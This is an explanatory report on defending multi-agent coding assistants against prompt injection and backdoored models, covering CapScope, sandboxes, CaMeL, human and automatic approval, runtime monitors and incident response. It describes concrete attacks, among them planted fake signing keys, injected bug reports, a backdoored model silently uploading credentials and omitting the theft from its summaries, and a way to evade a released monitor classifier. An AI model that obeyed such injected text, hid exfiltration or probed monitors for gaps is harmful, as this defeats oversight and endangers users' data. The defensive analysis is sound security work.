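Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions its job requires. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, apply this to coding assistants that split their work among several agents. In their example, one agent runs the tests and another edits the source code. An attacker plants a test file that prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed, along with a replacement key. If an agent puts that key into the source code, the attacker can forge logins. But the agent that reads the notice is the one running the tests, and it has no permission to edit source files.

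Their system, CapScope, sets the permissions before any agent has read the repository's contents. A language model receives only the programmer's request and the list of file names, and proposes what the task will need. Ordinary code checks the proposal and freezes it. Each permission is a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is a type of action (read, write or execute) and φ is a test of the details, such as whether a file lies in a certain folder. A tool call with details *a* goes ahead only if the agent holds a permission of the right type for which φ(*a*) is true. When an agent delegates work, each new permission φ′ must satisfy

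φ′(*a*) ⇒ φ(*a*) for every *a*,

where φ belongs to a permission on the frozen list. Injected text can therefore influence what an agent asks for, but it cannot widen what the task as a whole may do.

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five Python repair tasks, with malicious instructions planted in five kinds of place. The injected action ran in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three other arrangements, one of which applied a single policy to all the agents. The agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and between 68 and 72 under the other arrangements. Five tasks are too few to show how often CapScope would interfere with a programmer's everyday work.

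CapScope does not help when the agent that reads the malicious text already has the permission the attacker needs. For example, an agent that edits source code may read a malicious instruction in a comment in that same code. A permitted command can also do more than its name suggests. Running the tests, for instance, executes whatever code is in the repository, and CapScope does not check what that code does.

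### Sandboxes and restricted outbound traffic

Programs inside a sandbox can reach only the files and network addresses that the company has made available, so a malicious test cannot read a programmer's private keys if the sandbox does not contain them.

In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) compared several sandboxes with their own system. They used 17 office tasks, such as finding related research or sorting bug reports, and 89 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. They also ran 19 prompt injection attacks under the worst-case assumption that once the attacker's text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote from then on. The results therefore measure the defences, not the model's own resistance. In the runs below, nobody was available to approve anything.

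| Defence | Office tasks completed | Command-line tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox, with common sites allowed and important settings files protected | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox, with read-only files and access only to package sites | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

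The standard sandbox removed most of the danger but lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 18 percentage points, mainly because it blocked websites that the office tasks needed. The three attacks that succeeded against it were repeats of a single attack, which wrote a VS Code settings file of the kind the Miasma worm used. The strict sandbox stopped every attack but made the agent almost useless for command-line work.

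A list of permitted addresses cannot stop malware that steals data through a permitted address, as the ARTEX agent's malware did. Kim and colleagues add that fetching a public web page is harmless unless the address contains confidential text, which a fixed list does not check for.

Flowsh tries to make that distinction by giving each file and web response two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from several sources takes on the restrictions of them all. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. Flowsh allows a command to send data out only if the recipient may read everything that went into that data, or if everything the agent has read came from trusted sources. The checks slow the agent down. Short commands took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less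 than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox.

Kim and colleagues assume that the model and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, so Flowsh does not guarantee protection against poisoned models or poisoned tools. Under the rule just described, a backdoored model that had read only trusted files could send a confidential file anywhere. SilentCall's exact command would probably steal little, because the sandbox clears the environment variables it was meant to upload, but an attacker could easily choose a different file.

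### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads outside material. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, gives a short account of its parts. If a programmer asks the coding assistant to summarise this week's bug reports and send the summary to a colleague called Priya, it works as follows:

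1. A planning model reads the request and the tool descriptions, but no bug reports. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the reports, summarise them, send the result to Priya.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the reports in a variable whose contents the planning model never reads.
3. A second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the reports and writes the summary.
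4. Before the message goes out, the interpreter checks it against the company's policies. Every value has a record of where it came from and who may read it.

A bug report that contains instructions for the assistant to email the source code to a stranger can corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a step to the program.

The protection holds up well against attackers who adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences and five models by having a language model rewrite each injection over six rounds, telling it only whether each attempt had worked. PIGuard, a filter that looks for suspicious text, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models, and *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly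 slower than filters and prompts.

The losses make sense given the assistant's original job, which was to find out why the login test had failed and fix it. A planning model cannot specify the repair before anyone has read the error message. Requests like this are also the most dangerous when there is no defence. On an unprotected GPT-4o-mini agent, Ma and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside material, such as a to-do list on a website, compared with 43% to 64% when the user named the action.

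CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler et al. (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One database entry contained a malicious instruction. The agent that read the database correctly handled the entry as data, but the coordinating agent then pasted the resulting summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, passes such material to the next agent in a separate variable that that agent's planning model cannot read.

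On a benchmark with 949 attacks per model, the average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On a different set of 112 industrial tasks, ordinary CaMeL reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. The newest models benefited little or not at all in this test, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence and only 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. CaMeL would give a company a guarantee that does not depend on the model's training, but whether that justifies a 13-point drop in task completion depends on what the agent can damage.

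An attacker can also get past the basic design with false data instead of instructions. A bug report might imitate the tracker's layout so that part of its text looks like a separate entry from another sender. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models alone and 23.1% with its normal policies. Only a strict version, which also tracks how one value indirectly influences another, reduced the rate to zero, and complete policies of that kind are hard to write for a real company. CaMeL also trusts its tool descriptions and its planning model. A poisoned description would reach the planner directly, and a backdoored planner could write the theft into the program, leaving only the policies to stop it.

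### Human approval

The traditional safeguard is to ask a person for approval before the agent does anything consequential, such as deleting a branch, publishing a package or paying an invoice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show that users are careless.

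Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session. At one point, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, which is consistent with fatigue. The testers had less to lose than real programmers because they were not working on their own projects, but knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Anthropic published the study to support replacing these requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result, but that interest does not easily explain such a wide gap.

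People appear to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, though no doubt often because they prefer another approach rather than because they noticed a danger. Designs that request approval less often could therefore make it more useful. When Kim and colleagues required approval for every action that a defence could not guarantee was safe, the lax sandbox produced 9.7 requests per completed command-line task and Flowsh produced 0.4. Flowsh also completed fewer of the tasks, 67.8% compared with 77.5%. No attack succeeded with either, but the simulated approver never made a mistake. With approvers like Anthropic's testers, most of the attacks on the lax sandbox would have succeeded.

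Approval also cannot protect people from actions they cannot judge. Some approval windows hide part of a tool call, as described earlier, and even a short command can start a script whose effects are not visible in the command itself.

### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. A language model reviews each risky action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. A hijacked agent therefore cannot use its explanations to persuade the reviewer, and an instruction in a web page never reaches the reviewer. A quick yes-or-no check clears most actions, and the model reasons at length only about those that fail it.

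In an early evaluation, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Because there were so few real cases, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly authorise overwriting its history. For self-directed agents, this is the most important weakness, because their actions are usually related to the task in some way.

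Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands from the tester study. Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts in an outside evaluation succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. That result is weak evidence for auto mode, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without such a safeguard. The agent usually needs only one retry after a wrongly blocked action, so it probably completes only slightly less work, although Anthropic has not published a comparison of task completion with and without the reviewer. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and asks the user, or shuts the agent down if nobody is there.

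### SilentCall's runtime monitor

Auto mode belongs to one company's product. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that anyone running an agent could put in front of it, and tested it on their own backdoor. It needs no access to the model's weights. It works in two stages because a dangerous command is sometimes exactly what the user asked for:

- **A classifier screens every call.** It is a small language model with 66 million parameters, which labels each call safe, warning or critical in about 4 milliseconds. The researchers trained it on 11,671 examples, none of which contained SilentCall's command.
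- **A judge examines the critical calls.** This is a larger language model that reads the conversation so far and decides whether the user's request justifies the call.

The test set had 10,007 calls, of which 6,826 were harmless and 3,181 contained the malicious upload.

| Configuration | Malicious calls caught | Harmless calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
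| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge (recommended) | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

For an assistant that makes 1,000 harmless calls a day, the recommended version would raise

1,000 × 0.0173 ≈ 17 false alarms,

or roughly one every half hour of a working day. The classifier alone would raise about 164. GPT-5 nano would reduce the number to about seven, but the company would have to send its conversations to an outside provider, which it had chosen a downloaded model to avoid.

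The delay would be shorter than the table suggests. The classifier sent 42.9% of the test calls to the judge, but nearly a third of the test calls were attacks, and every attack went to the judge. Of the harmless calls, only 16.35% did. Since the judge takes about 1.2 seconds, the average delay in ordinary use would be around

0.004 + 0.1635 × 1.2 ≈ 0.2 seconds.

The perfect detection rate is much weaker evidence than 3,181 successes would normally be, because **all 3,181 malicious calls contained the same command**. The classifier examines only the call and not the conversation, so it gave the command practically the same score every time and in effect passed one test. The 3,181 conversations do test whether context can mislead the judge, and the smallest judge was misled twice. Both times, the user had been asking about credentials for the storage service that the attack used, so the upload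 looked relevant.

Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give no margin of error for the detection rate. The false-positive rate is more informative because the harmless calls included thousands of different commands, though language models had written the conversations they came from. The results also depend on the settings. In an earlier run at the serving program's default level of randomness, the judge caught only 73% of the attacks and flagged 29% of the harmless calls.

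An attacker could also prepare for this monitor, because the researchers plan to release the classifier. A malicious publisher could try commands until the classifier passed one as safe, then train a model to use that command, which the judge would never examine. A company could make this harder by training a classifier on its own agents' normal work and keeping it private.

### Agents outside the monitor

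A monitor's detection rate applies only to the agents connected to it, and even a leading laboratory can leave some out. According to the outline in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, one section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report deals with an instance in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and ran without monitoring. A company therefore also needs a complete list of its agents and a way to notice when one is running unmonitored.

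### After an incident

If the coding assistant uploads a password, the company first needs a reliable record of what happened. It cannot rely on the assistant's own summary, since SilentCall's models never mentioned the theft. A useful log contains the full text that the model received, each tool call and its result, the identity that made the call, and the exact versions of the model, templates and tools. The company should store the log where the agent cannot change it, and protect it because it will contain secrets. Investigators can then see which credentials the agent used and which files it opened, and they may also be able to rerun the task and find the cause.

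Revoking the assistant's credentials stops further use of them only if the company knows about all of them. A single overlooked credential can let an intruder back in, as may have happened to Microsoft's durabletask project. Revoking credentials is simpler if each agent has its own identity, because the company can cut off one agent without locking out the programmer. But an intruder may already have used the old token to create a new one or to infect another project.

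Shutting an agent down stops what it is doing but may not remove the cause. The OpenClaw worm, for example, persisted in a configuration file across restarts. The company has to find out when the attack began and restore the agent's memory, settings and tools from copies made before then. A shutdown can also cause damage, as when GitHub disabled Microsoft's repositories and disrupted customers' deployments.

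A company can reverse some effects of an agent's actions if it has prepared for them. Flowsh holds a command's file changes in a temporary layer until they pass its checks, and version control and backups can restore most files afterwards. A bank may be able to recall a payment if it hears about the mistake in time. Once data has left the network, the company can replace a stolen password, but it cannot make a stranger delete a copy of its source code or its customers' medical records.
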